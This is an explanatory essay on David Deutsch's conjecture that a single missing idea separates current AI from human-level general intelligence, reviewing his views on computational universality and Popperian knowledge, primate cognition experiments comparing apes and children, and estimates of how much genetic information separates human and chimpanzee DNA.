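# Whether one key idea separates current AI from human-level general intelligence

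## The argument that one idea may be missing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that can do the full range of cognitive work that humans can do. Some researchers expect it to come from larger versions of existing systems, while others expect it to require further discoveries. The physicist David Deutsch proposed in *Creative blocks*, an October 2012 essay for *Aeon Magazine*, that a single idea may be all that is missing, and that it "will have to be one of the best ideas ever".

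Deutsch, who works at Oxford and founded the theory of quantum computation, drew the proposal from biology. He argued that humans have general intelligence and apes do not, yet human DNA differs little from chimpanzee DNA, so the information behind the ability must lie within that small difference. The argument takes up only a few lines at the end of the essay and depends on views about computation and knowledge that Deutsch had worked out over the preceding three decades. Without those views, it is hard to see why he thought one idea could be enough, or why he thought nobody was close to having it.

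### Why Deutsch holds that AGI is possible

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory and time. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is universal in the same sense. Deutsch (1985) observed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that people who design computers soon reach a point where extra hardware no longer adds to the functions that the machine can compute. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church conjectured that Turing's machine can compute anything that one would naturally call computable.

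Deutsch's paper restated the conjecture as a claim about physics: a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system, which includes any object on which someone could do an experiment. "Finite means" rules out, for example, infinitely many parts moving at once. A simulation is perfect if the computer, running some program and treated as a black box, gives outputs that no experiment could distinguish, even statistically, from those of the system itself. Turing's machine fails this standard in classical physics, because classical objects pass through a continuum of states and the machine can accept only a countable number of inputs. Deutsch therefore described a quantum version of the universal machine and showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. The quantum machine can compute only those functions of whole numbers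 that Turing's machine can also compute.

Deutsch wrote in the Aeon essay that he had proved the conjecture in the 1980s. He put the point more carefully in Naval's *The Deutsch Files III* (2024), an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant and the writer Brett Hall, where he said that Turing's conjecture is true in physics *if* quantum theory is true. The 1985 paper gives the principle the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single observation could refute it, but a well-tested theory that contradicted it would.

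A brain is a physical object, so if the principle of universality holds, some program would make a suitable computer do whatever a brain does, including think. Deutsch therefore rejects the view that AGI is impossible. He says Turing's claim that a program could have all the attributes of a human brain divided intellectuals into those who thought AGI was impossible and those who thought it was imminent. In his view, the first camp was wrong because it did not understand universality, and the second because it did not understand that what sets human brains apart is unlike anything else programmers ask a program to do. Universality implies that the right program exists, but it does not show programmers how to write it.

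### Conjecture, criticism and the universal explainer

Deutsch draws on the philosopher Karl Popper to explain what the program would have to do. Popper opposed inductivism, the view that people derive theories from repeated experience by assuming that the future will be like the past. Deutsch argues against this view with the example of the calendar. For thousands of days, the year he saw always began with 19, yet he was not surprised when it first began with 20. He expected the change because he understood how people number years, which he had not learned by extrapolating from those days.

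Popper held that knowledge begins with a problem. People guess at an explanation, then look for faults in it by argument and, where possible, by experiment. Most guesses fail. People keep one that survives until they find a better one, but they can never certify it as true. They use experience to test their guesses, but the guesses do not come from experience. For the same reason, Deutsch, in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), finds Bayesian updating (the rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses as evidence comes in) inadequate as an account of thought. He argues that it can choose among existing hypotheses but cannot produce a new one.

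Deutsch uses "creating explanations" to mean something every healthy child does, although the same ability also produced quantum mechanics. His example is a person learning to make fire by watching somebody else cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To copy the procedure, the learner has to guess what each action is for. Deutsch argues that children learn language the same way, by guessing what other people mean and correcting the guesses.

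Deutsch treats this ability as the defining one partly because explanations let people reach solutions that no series of small workable steps would lead to. Biological evolution also produces knowledge by varying and selecting, but every intermediate form has to survive. He told Naval that evolution could never produce a system for deflecting asteroids, since an impact comes once in millions of years and no partial defence would help an animal in the meantime. An aeronautical engineer driving to work, by contrast, can wonder whether wings should be made of paper, see why that wouldn't work and drop the idea without building anything.

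The other part is generality. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch took AGI to mean a system capable of every type of human cognition, which he said would include doing science and art, falling in love, and being good or evil. So far this matches the usual definition. But rather than use a list of tasks, he identifies such a system by the one ability he thinks the others come from, which is creating new explanations. He calls any being with that ability a person, and he told Nautilus that the word covers beings on other planets if they have it.

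Deutsch uses the term *universal explainer* for a mind that can create any explanation that any other mind could, given enough time and memory. He holds that humans are universal explainers. The astronomer Martin Rees disagrees, suggesting that some extraterrestrials may understand things humans never could, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replied, in the interview with Patel, that brains are universal computers, limited by their hardware only in speed and memory, both of which technology can extend. If a certain kind of insight required a special part of the brain, he argued, an artificial device could do the same job.

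To be a universal explainer, a system must be a universal computer and also have the right program. A laptop is a universal computer but explains nothing. Deutsch applies this distinction to animals too. He told Patel that it should be possible in principle to give an ape a fully human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, though he thought doing so would be highly immoral. He guessed that the ape's smaller memory would not prevent it. On this view, apes lack the right program. Genes can supply a program, or at least the beginnings of one, which is why DNA is relevant to the argument.

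### The argument step by step

Spelled out, the closing lines of the essay contain six claims.

1. *Humans can create new explanations and apes cannot.* Deutsch offers this as an observation. He cites Richard Byrne's research on gorillas, which he takes to show that apes learn useful behaviours from one another without ever understanding what the behaviours are for. Byrne could observe only the behaviour; that apes lack the ability altogether is Deutsch's interpretation.

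2. *DNA carries what makes the difference.* This is an inference, and it needs the premise that the difference is inborn, which Deutsch takes for granted.

3. *Human and chimpanzee DNA differ relatively little.* This is an observation from genetics. Deutsch speaks of a "relatively tiny number of differences" and puts no figure on it.

4. *So little information is needed to specify the ability.* Another inference: whatever a human has that an ape lacks must fit inside the genetic difference between them.

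5. *So one idea may be all that is missing.* Here Deutsch passes from an amount of information to a number of ideas. He gives no rule for converting one into the other.

6. *That idea would still be among the best ever.* Nothing about DNA leads to this. It is a judgement about the worth of the idea, and it seems to rest on how unlike other programs Deutsch takes the human mind to be.

The argument starts from a difference in kind, meaning that one mind has an ability the other lacks altogether, not just more of the same ability. Deutsch presents the point about DNA as a consequence of seeing that general intelligence is qualitatively different from other abilities. If humans only had more of what apes have, there would be no separate ability whose specification one could look for in the genome.

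Deutsch also makes one claim more strongly than the other. He writes that the information "must" be encoded in the genetic differences, but only that it is "plausible" that a single idea is missing. In *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader at the time singled out the sentence about DNA as controversial. Deutsch has never claimed to have proved that a single idea is missing. He told Naval that nobody can prove anything about AGI without a theory of AGI, because you cannot prove something about a thing that you cannot define. The claim is a conjecture in Popper's sense, something to criticise and perhaps discard.

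### What had to be cleared away first

Deutsch argued that the field would have to give up certain misconceptions about knowledge before anyone could find the idea. Giving them up would not supply the answer, but he thought the answer should not be all that difficult once people put the problem in the right terms. This is an odd expectation, since he also called the idea one of the best ever.

Deutsch thought the chief misconception was inductivism, the view that minds extract theories from data. If they did, a programmer could hope to reach AGI by building better extractors. But if theories begin as guesses, the programmer needs to know how a mind comes up with guesses worth criticising, and Deutsch thought nobody knew. He saw a related error in behaviourism, which describes a mind by its inputs and outputs and by the rewards and punishments that shape them. He wrote in *Aeon Magazine* that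 psychologists had largely abandoned behaviourism, while computer scientists still hoped to create human-type cognition along its lines.

Deutsch argued that the usual technique of setting a testable objective and training a program to meet it cannot lead to AGI, however well it works elsewhere. Someone who wants a program to convert temperatures can state in advance which output should go with each input. But if the task is to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity, a list of acceptable outputs would have to contain the explanation. Whoever wrote the list would already have created it.

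Deutsch argues that every improvement in chess programs since Turing's first design of 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to lines of play likely to end in checkmate or, failing that, a draw. An AGI could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide in the middle of a game to play for the most interesting position, refuse to play, or invent another game. A chess engine plays well because its designers have ruled out those alternatives. The summary of Deutsch and Siskin's talk *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* draws on this contrast when it describes an AI, considered as a computer program, as the opposite of an AGI.

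It also explains the harshest sentence in the 2012 essay, that the field of AGI "has made no progress whatever during the entire six decades of its existence". Deutsch had said much the same a year earlier in his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, where, as quoted in *AGI and the Beginning of Infinity*, he blamed the lack of progress on an unsolved philosophical problem. He knew that programs were getting better at many things, but he did not count this as progress towards AGI because none of it explained how a mind creates an explanation. He also did not accept good performance by itself as evidence. Turing's test, for example, judges a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. Deutsch's objection was that an observer who sees only a program's behaviour cannot tell how much of the knowledge on display the program created and how much its makers put in.

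Deutsch's verdict reflects its time, when no program could hold a conversation on any subject its user chose or write working software on request. Even then, a participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that probabilistic graphical models, which represent how uncertain quantities depend on one another, had been a very important advance. Deutsch's doubts now extend to language models, whose limitations he discussed in July 2026 in the University of Oxford's *Technology, Computation and Superintelligence* series.

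### How the claim differs from forecasts and from faith in computing power

Deutsch said he could agree with people who think AGI is imminent only in that it may be one idea away. A single missing idea might occur to someone next week or in three hundred years, and knowing that only one is missing would not tell anybody when it will be found. Deutsch and Siskin list among the points of the talk that AGI is inevitable, that it is very hard, and that there is no sign that it is imminent. These points are consistent with Deutsch's argument from DNA, because that argument concerns how much is missing and he denies in general that anyone can predict discoveries.

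He disagrees even more with those who think that AGI needs only more computing power. In 2012 he wrote that expecting to create AGI without first understanding how it works is like expecting skyscrapers to learn to fly if people build them tall enough. He still thought so twelve years later, when he told Naval that nobody would attain AGI simply by using huge amounts of computing power. He guessed that he could write the program on his own computer if he knew how. He was therefore wary of proposals to regulate AGI. If AGI does not need huge computing power, he said, such rules might stop him from using his own computer for the work he wants to do.

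Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also believes that something is missing. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI probably needs one or two more big innovations on top of scaling, which means making models larger and training them with more data and computing power. But he was sure that large models of the present type would be a key component of AGI. Deutsch's argument includes no such component, because it starts from the difference between apes and humans, and apes have no language model.

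## Whether human intelligence differs in kind from that of apes

Deutsch's argument starts from the claim that humans can create explanations and apes cannot. Charles Darwin took the opposite view in *The Descent of Man* (1871), writing that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, "certainly is one of degree and not of kind".

Darwin held that apes remember, plan and communicate as humans do, only less well. If the difference were one of kind, no improvement in what apes already do could close it. There could also be a threshold. Humans may have more of the same ingredients, which begin to do something new at a certain quantity. For example, a small lump of enriched uranium gives off a little heat, while a somewhat larger lump of the same metal sustains a chain reaction. Someone who saw only the two lumps might well think they were different substances.

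### The jump to universality

Deutsch's own account of how a difference in kind could arise involves something like a threshold. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he describes a "jump to universality", in which people or evolution keep improving a system for some limited purpose until one more small change lets it do everything of a certain type. One of his examples is the writing of numbers.

The ancient Greeks used letters as numerals. Nine letters stood for 1 to 9, nine for 10 to 90 and nine for 100 to 900, so 27 letters covered every number up to 999. Beyond that a scribe needed new signs. In general, writing every number below 10^k this way takes 9k signs, so a scribe who knows a fixed number of signs can only write numbers up to some limit. In the modern system, a digit's value depends on its place, and each place is worth ten times the one to its right, so ten digits are enough to write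 any whole number, however large.

The change of rule is small, and Babylonian scribes had already made most of it. h2g2's *Number Systems Through the Ages* explains that the third position in their system counted multiples of 3,600 (60 squared), and that scribes could add as many further positions as they liked. But they had no sign for zero, so 1 looked the same as 60, and 65 the same as 3,605. Adding a sign for an empty place removes this ambiguity without changing the rest of the system.

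If an ape and a child solve the same puzzle, the ape may be drawing on a stock of solutions and the child on a rule that would solve every puzzle of that type. Their success on this one puzzle cannot show whether they differ in this way. Number systems can hide a similar difference. A shepherd could write 347 in either Greek letters or modern digits and might never notice that the Greek system is more limited. The limit shows only when somebody needs a number for which that system has no sign.

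Deutsch thinks the jump to human intelligence was more or less an accident. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, he argues that innovation could have played almost no part in the evolution of the human brain, because for hundreds of thousands of years hardly anyone innovated. The advantage came from preserving useful knowledge, such as how to make clothes and campfires, by copying one's elders. On his account, a mind that could guess the purpose of the actions it copied could go on to explain other things.

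### Hard cases for the definitions

Some humans do not show the ability that is supposed to set humans apart. Newborns do not explain anything, and toddlers do not do especially well on simple tests of reasoning. *Nonverbal Rationality?* describes an experiment in which two-year-old children, dogs and pigs dealt with two informants, one of them unreliable. All three groups grew warier of both informants instead of singling out the unreliable one, though to different degrees. If current performance were the criterion, two-year-olds would be classed with dogs and pigs. Anyone who believes in a difference in kind must therefore mean an ability that a child will develop given an ordinary upbringing, and such potential is harder to test than present behavior.

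Children raised without language are better evidence for a difference in kind. Deaf children in hearing families where nobody signs often invent their own gestures and put them in a regular order. When Nicaragua opened schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, pupils who had not been taught to sign created a new sign language together, and later pupils made it more systematic. No group of apes has done anything similar. The pupils had one another, however. Genie, an American girl whose father kept her in isolation until she was 13, later learned many words but little grammar, though nobody can separate the effects of missing language from those of the abuse.

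Stone Age people produced no science. Deutsch calls them "barely people", but he means the content of their thoughts. He holds that they had the full ability and used it as children to learn their culture, and that their societies then suppressed any wish to depart from it. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a creature can have a universal mind and show almost no outward sign of it for hundreds of thousands of years, and a defender of apes could make the same claim about them. Deutsch replies that learning to make fire already takes explanation, whereas nothing apes copy does, so his case depends heavily on how apes copy.

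The bonobo Kanzi, who died in 2025, is the hardest case for the view that human intelligence differs in kind from that of apes. He learned lexigrams, printed symbols that stand for words, by using them with his carers rather than through formal training. According to *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, his symbols included abstract ones such as "good". He also followed odd spoken requests, such as one to put the soap in the refrigerator (*Animals as Communication Partners*). In 1993 Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported giving 660 spoken requests to Kanzi, then aged eight, and to a two-year-old girl named Alia. Kanzi carried out 72 per cent correctly and Alia 66 per cent. Children go on to speak in sentences of any length, but Kanzi mostly produced only one or two symbols at a time.

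### The same tests for apes and children

Esther Herrmann and colleagues made the broadest direct comparison in 2007, giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool that would work, and six the social world, such as learning from a demonstration or following someone's gaze. Children and chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent on the physical tasks, and orangutans about 59. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74 per cent and the apes roughly half that.

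The chimpanzees, who were ten years old on average (*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*), matched toddlers on the physical tasks but fell far behind on the social ones. The gap seems specific to social skills, and Herrmann's team took it as evidence against the idea that humans simply have more general intelligence. Both results call for caution. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 18 macaques and baboons and found their results largely comparable with those of apes. Ravens have also done about as well as apes on a similar battery. If such tests miss real differences between ravens and chimpanzees, they may also miss differences between chimpanzees and children. In the social tasks, the experimenters were human, which may have helped the children.

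If humans differed from apes only in degree, with more of every ability, they should do better on every component of intelligence. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported an exception in 2007. They flashed five numerals on a touchscreen and then covered them with white squares, which the subject had to touch in ascending order of the hidden numerals. When the numerals stayed up for 650 milliseconds, university students and Ayumu, a five-year-old chimpanzee, both got about 80 per cent of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for a glance around the screen, Ayumu still got about 80 per cent right, while the students fell to about 40. But Ayumu had practised far more, and in 2009 Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people matched his accuracy after extensive practice. The experiment gives no good reason to think that chimpanzees have better memories than humans, but it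 makes it hard to argue that this kind of short-term memory is what apes lack.

### Relations and hidden causes

In "Darwin's mistake" (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli made the best-known modern case for a difference in kind. They accepted that animals perceive relations, for example that one stick is longer than another. But they argued that only humans reason about relations apart from how things look, by assigning things to roles such as cause and effect and noticing when two situations have the same structure.

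Much of their case concerned a test called relational matching. The subject sees a pair of identical shapes, AA, and must choose between BB and CD. BB is correct because its shapes are also identical, even though they differ from those in AA. Some apes and monkeys pass, but Penn and his co-authors replied that an animal can do so without grasping sameness, by matching the amount of variety on the card. Joël Fagot, Edward Wasserman and Michael Young had trained two baboons on cards with 16 icons. They measured variety as entropy, which is zero bits when all the icons are the same and four bits when all 16 differ. With only two icons on a card, the contrast shrinks to one bit. The baboons got worse as the number of icons fell, although the number should not matter to an animal that has the concept of sameness.

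Povinelli had reached a similar view from the tool experiments in *Folk Physics for Apes*. According to a summary by the primatologist Andrew Whiten, quoted on the bookseller NHBS's page for the book, Povinelli concluded that humans can represent causes nobody can see, such as gravity and force, while chimpanzees are limited to what they can perceive. In one task, a chimpanzee had to push a treat out of a transparent tube without letting it drop into a trap in the middle. One animal learned to push from the correct end, but she went on avoiding the trap after the experimenters turned the tube so that the trap lay on top, where it could catch nothing. She looks as if she was following a rule about appearances ("push from the end farther from the treat") without any idea of falling, but her behavior doesn't show that she lacked the idea. Many adult humans also avoided the harmless trap when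 Francisco Silva and colleagues gave them a similar problem in 2005, presumably because avoiding it had no disadvantage.

A more recent test with hidden breadsticks is more relevant because the apes had to work out from the movement of the visible ends whether the hidden part was intact or broken. *Orangutans and chimpanzees show evidence of inferring when a hidden breadstick* reports that only one of 12 apes passed the first experiment. Small changes in procedure helped a few more, though they may have learned a shortcut. The study as a whole found some evidence that apes can make the inference, but they do not readily apply this ability to a new problem.

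In a reply published in the same issue as the article by Penn and his co-authors, Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie argued that relational language supports relational thinking in both humans and apes. In a 1997 experiment, chimpanzees that had learned to use plastic tokens for "same" and "different" passed the matching test, while chimpanzees without such training usually failed. Young children also find the test hard, and hearing the words "same" and "different" helps them. On this view, chimpanzees lack the relational language that people usually teach their children. In 2015, Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported that two hooded crows passed the test without any training in relations, having learned only to match identical cards. Penn's objection still applies, because the crows could also have used variety. But if they grasped the relation, relational matching cannot be the ability that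 separates humans from every other animal.

### Calls, beliefs and pretence

Since early 2025, researchers have tested three more abilities once thought unique to humans. The first was compositionality, which means building the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts. Berthet (2025), in *Bonobo vocal communication and the evolution of compositionality*, illustrates its two forms with English phrases. A "blond dancer" is blond and is a dancer, so the meanings simply add up, which linguists call trivial compositionality. In "bad dancer", one word changes what the other contributes, since a bad dancer is not necessarily a bad person. Most researchers had thought that animals never combined signals in this second way.

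Mélissa Berthet recorded wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo for five months and noted some 300 details of context for each call, such as whether the caller was feeding and how others reacted (Scientific American, *Bonobos' Complex Calls Share an Extraordinary Trait with Human Language*). A statistical procedure then mapped each call type by the contexts in which bonobos used it. *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) concludes that every call type occurs in at least one compositional combination, and that three combinations are nontrivial. In one of these, a high hoot ("pay attention to me") followed by a low hoot ("I am excited") seemed to mean that the caller was in distress.

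This result is now in serious doubt. In *Structure without semantics*, Wartel, Lind and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis on 10,000 datasets of random values. The analysis found significant relationships in 34.5 per cent of them, and in 84.3 per cent when the random data kept the original pattern of missing values. They then shuffled the labels on the real calls. About 26 per cent of the shuffled datasets separated the call types at least as well as the true labels did, far above the usual 5 per cent threshold. The original evidence was also thin, with only 5 to 18 observations for each of the 19 combinations. However, the shuffling test checks for differences in context between any of the calls, including single ones. Few primatologists doubt that bonobos use different calls in different situations, so failing to detect even this suggests that the dataset is too noisy to decide the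 matter either way.

The chimpanzee evidence is larger. Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues recorded 4,323 utterances from 53 wild chimpanzees, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The implications of chimpanzee call combinations for the origins of language*. They found that chimpanzees expand meanings in several ways by combining calls, whereas earlier studies had reported at most one way per species. Klinedinst (2025) points out in *Compositionality in human and animal communication* that only one combination unambiguously fits each of the two patterns that could indicate a rule, so the chimpanzees might have learned the meaning of each pair of calls as a unit, as people learn an idiom. *Call combination order and iterations may shift meaning* has since reported something similar in a monkey, the sooty mangabey. Females use a grunt followed by a twitter mostly while feeding, and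 the reverse order mostly when being friendly to infants.

Members of the team that studied the chimpanzees do not think their results show language. In *Utterance evolution*, Crockford, Wittig and Girard-Buttoz (2026) write that only humans have so far shown generative communication, whose rules extend to new signals and situations and can freely produce new messages. They add that researchers should no longer assume this is unique to humans, but should test it. If the chimpanzee results hold, humans are not the only species that combines meaningful signals, but they may still be the only one that does so without limit.

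The work on belief is more solid. *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chimpanzees weigh evidence or just follow the latest clue. Each chimpanzee chose between two places after getting a clue that food was in one of them, then chose again after a clue favouring the other. The abstract of an ESPP conference talk, *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), gives details of these experiments and a later one. In the first two, 15 chimpanzees changed their minds significantly more often when the first clue had been the weaker one. In another, 22 chimpanzees chose a place where they had seen food through blurry glass. The experimenter then showed them that they had been looking at a picture of an apple. This told them nothing about the other place, yet they switched more often than when the experimenter showed them an ordinary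 transparent screen. They seem to have understood that their reason for the first choice was gone. A further experiment, on whether chimpanzees take account of what a competitor has been able to see, only just reached statistical significance.

In *Chimps can reason and rethink their choices, just like humans*, Emily Sanford reached Darwin's conclusion that the difference between humans and apes is "more like a continuum" than a categorical leap. That seems right for weighing evidence, which people had thought a mark of human rationality, but other results limit how far the claim extends. In one task, experimenters hide two treats in four cups, one treat in each pair, and then show the ape the contents of one cup. If that cup is empty, its partner must hold food, so a perfect reasoner would always pick the partner. *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*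 discusses an earlier study in which chimpanzees went to the other pair in 52 per cent of such trials, compared with the 66 per cent expected if they had chosen at random. They had evidently learned something from the empty cup, but they did not treat it as certain that its partner held food.

The evidence for pretence in apes comes from one animal, a bonobo named Kanzi. *Evidence for representation of pretend objects by Kanzi, a language trained bonobo* (Bastos and Krupenye) reports tests done when he was 43. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two transparent cups, pretended to empty one of them and asked where the juice was. Kanzi pointed to the correct cup in 68 per cent of trials (Tamisiea, 2026, *Can bonobos use their imagination?*). When offered a cup of real juice beside a pretend one, he took the real juice 77.8 per cent of the time (Live Science, *Kanzi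 the bonobo could play pretend*), so he probably did not think the pretend juice was real. With imaginary grapes in jars, he was right in 31 of 45 trials, where guessing would give 22 or 23.

Juan Carlos Gómez, a psychologist at St Andrews, suggested another explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Bonobo Kanzi shows that the ability to imagine is not unique* (2026). Kanzi may have learned that the right answer is a cup with something in it, and chosen the one nobody had tipped out in case it held something he could not see. The comparative psychologist Michael Tomasello told The Independent's *Do apes have imagination?* that he would need to see Kanzi himself pretend to pour water. *Do Great Apes Use Iconic Gestures?* describes old reports of apes doing roughly that. Koko, a gorilla, made slurping sounds over a doll's empty cup at about four, and Viki, a chimpanzee, tugged a pull-toy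 that was not there. Both grew up among humans, and the observations had no controls. Apes may still pretend only after a human upbringing, but that would not mean they are incapable of it.

Smithsonian magazine's *When Bonobos Know What You Don't, They'll Tell You* describes a study that bears on whether apes can keep track of what others know. Three bonobos, including Kanzi, pointed out a hidden treat more often and more quickly when their human partner had not seen where it went. But a problem the psychologist Engelsted noted in a comment on earlier research also applies here: without language, it seems impossible to tell reading a mind from cleverly reading behaviour.

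### Whether apes copy without understanding

Deutsch relies on different evidence, Byrne's research on gorillas. In the abridged version of his essay on the Oxford Martin School website (2012), he concludes from this research that the explanation of how ape cognition works "really is behaviouristic".

Byrne studied how mountain gorillas eat nettles. A gorilla strips the leaves from the stem, twists off the leaf stalks and folds the leaves so that most of the stings end up inside the bundle. Byrne proposed that young gorillas learn such routines by what he called behaviour parsing. A youngster repeatedly watches the routine, breaks the movement into actions it can already perform, and notices which actions regularly occur, in what order, and which ones other gorillas sometimes leave out. It can do this without knowing why gorillas fold the leaves. Deutsch takes up the idea in *The Evolution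 of Creativity*, a chapter of his book, where he argues that an ape can copy only actions whose meaning it already has, and that it connects them statistically, without working out how each one helps the others to function.

Deutsch's argument requires that apes never understand what they copy, but Byrne's account shows only that a gorilla *could* learn its routine without understanding it. The gorillas may not be copying at all. When Claudio Tennie and colleagues gave nettles to zoo gorillas in 2008, animals that had never watched a wild gorilla eat nettles used much the same technique as wild ones. If gorillas can work out the technique for themselves, their use of it is poor evidence about imitation of any kind.

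A 2005 experiment by Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten is direct evidence against the stronger claim. They showed young chimpanzees how to get food out of a box with a stick, and included useless steps such as poking the stick into a hole in the top. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied the useless steps too. When it was transparent and they could see that the top hole had no connection with the food, they mostly left those steps out. Children of three and four copied everything in both conditions. The chimpanzees must have had some grasp of what the actions were for, at least where they could see the parts touch. Deutsch could reply that this is perception and not explanation. Perhaps so, but apes would then differ from humans in understanding only the causes they can see, as Povinelli proposed, rather than in having no understanding at all.

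Wild chimpanzees also help their young to learn. *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* (Hernandez-Aguilar, 2026) reports 33 tool transfers in Senegal, mostly between mothers and offspring. Except when the owner had already abandoned the tool, the giver then spent less time using tools and the recipient spent more. The study classifies this as a type of teaching because it disadvantages the giver and benefits the learner. But most of these mothers merely let their offspring take the tool, which they could do without knowing what the offspring failed to understand.

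### What an experiment could settle

None of the recent experiments required an ape to come up with an explanation. The experimenters laid out the alternatives, usually two cups or boxes, and the ape picked one. Deutsch could accept every result and keep his claim, because he holds that choosing among existing hypotheses differs from creating a new one. This distinction makes his claim rather hard to test, because an ape cannot say what explanation it has thought of, and researchers would have to infer it from the ape's behavior. For instance, an ape might work out why one tool succeeds and then use the same principle on a problem that looks quite unlike the first and calls for different movements. The breadstick results give little reason to expect this, but they are far from ruling it out.

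A single ape's success takes an ability off the list of those thought to be unique to humans, while any number of failures may be due to strange materials, lack of practice or boredom. The list can therefore only get shorter, so its shrinking is weaker support for Darwin's view than it seems.

Humans and apes differ most in how they combine symbols. According to Crockford and colleagues, every mechanism for combining calls that researchers have documented in wild animals works on pairs. Human languages have rules that apply to their own results, so "great" can go before "grandmother", and again before "great grandmother", without limit. Klinedinst uses this to show how to tell a rule from a memorised list. A memorised list is finite, so a speaker who immediately understands a phrase longer than any she has met must be using a rule. Researchers could test apes in a similar way by giving them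 new symbols and checking whether they understand combinations they have never met. Passing would show that apes have a rule, though a rule limited to two symbols would still limit the length of their phrases.

That could establish a difference in reach, but not whether our ancestors got there by crossing a threshold or by acquiring something apes lack entirely, because the species in between are extinct. Children are the nearest substitute, since each of them starts without the ability and ends up with it. Learning to count gives a suggestive comparison. The psychologist Susan Carey describes in *The Origin of Concepts* (2009) how a child learns what "one" means, some months later "two", then "three", and soon afterwards seems to realise that each further word in the counting list means one more. Ayumu's mother, Ai, learned numerals in Matsuzawa's laboratory over many years, but each new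 numeral took about as much training as the one before, and she never seemed to reach a point where she could pick up the rest without it. The child's leap may also be less sudden than it looks, since Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner found in 2012 that many children who count correctly still do not know that adding one object to a set means moving on to the next number word.

Whether human intelligence differs in kind from that of apes matters for the rest of Deutsch's argument. If our ancestors' minds changed as Babylonian numerals did when they gained a zero, then something in the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees ought to correspond to the new rule. But if they changed as uranium does at critical mass, the genetic difference may only have given us more of what apes already have, with no new idea in it to find.

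## How much information separates human and chimpanzee DNA

A genome is written in four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. The human genome is about 3.1 billion letters long, and the chimpanzee genome is about the same length. Deutsch's argument works only if the difference between the two genomes is small and accounts for whatever sets human minds apart. Biologists' estimates of that difference range from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, depending on what they counted.

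### What "about 1 per cent" counts

The figure of 1 per cent came from protein-coding DNA, the small part of the genome that cells translate into proteins. It remained in use until 2005, when biologists could first compare nearly complete genomes, according to *Differences between human and chimpanzee genomes and their implications in gene expression* (Suntsova and Buzdin, 2020). That year, *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) presented a draft genome of a captive male chimpanzee named Clint. Where his DNA lined up with human DNA, 1.23 per cent of positions held different letters, which is about 35 million single-letter differences.

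This percentage leaves out stretches of DNA that only one species has. The consortium found about 5 million such insertions and deletions. Nearly half involved a single letter, but a few were many thousands of letters long. Together they total about 90 million letters, or 3 per cent of each genome. The percentage also leaves out rearrangements, such as the fusion of two ancestral chromosomes into human chromosome 2.

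The 2005 draft was weakest in long stretches of repeated DNA. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues sequenced those stretches too, in six ape species and with hardly any gaps (*Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, 2025). In their comparisons, 12.5 to 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either failed to align or had no simple one-to-one match. *Human and Chimpanzee* (The Panda's Thumb, 2025) puts the total for humans and chimpanzees at roughly 13 to 15 per cent by this measure.

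The same article uses a small example to explain how both figures can be right. Suppose two stretches of 60 letters differ at one position, and one of them also contains a nine-letter insertion. Counting mutations gives a difference of two in 60, or 3.3 per cent, while counting the letters that differ gives ten in 60, or 16.7 per cent. Why Evolution Is True's *Human and chimp genome comparison* (2025) calls the popular figure of 98 per cent similarity wrong. The Panda's Thumb, however, defends 1.2 per cent as the better measure of evolutionary distance, because one mutation can add or remove thousands of letters.

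The larger figure weakens Deutsch's argument less than it seems to. By the same measure, chimpanzees differ from one another by up to 8.8 per cent and gorillas by up to 13.8 per cent. Since two ordinary gorillas can differ that much, most of the DNA that differs probably has little to do with how an animal thinks. Yoo and colleagues also note that alignment works poorly in repetitive regions, so some of the measured difference comes from the method.

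### An estimate in bits

Deutsch speaks of information, which a percentage of letters does not measure. A better measure is the length of the shortest list of edits that would turn the genome of our last common ancestor with chimpanzees into a human one. The list includes only changes that arose on the human side after the split. If half of the 35 million single-letter differences arose on that side, the list includes about 17.5 million single-letter changes.

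Each edit has to give a position and a new letter. Three letters could replace the old one, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.) A full address among 3.1 billion positions would take about 31.5 bits, but that is wasteful, because the order of the edits does not matter. What counts is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of *N*. When *k* is much smaller than *N*, the cost per position is close to

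log₂(*N*/*k*) + log₂ *e* = log₂(177) + 1.44 ≈ 8.9 bits.

Each change takes about 10.5 bits to specify, including the new letter, so 17.5 million changes take about 184 million bits, or 23 megabytes.

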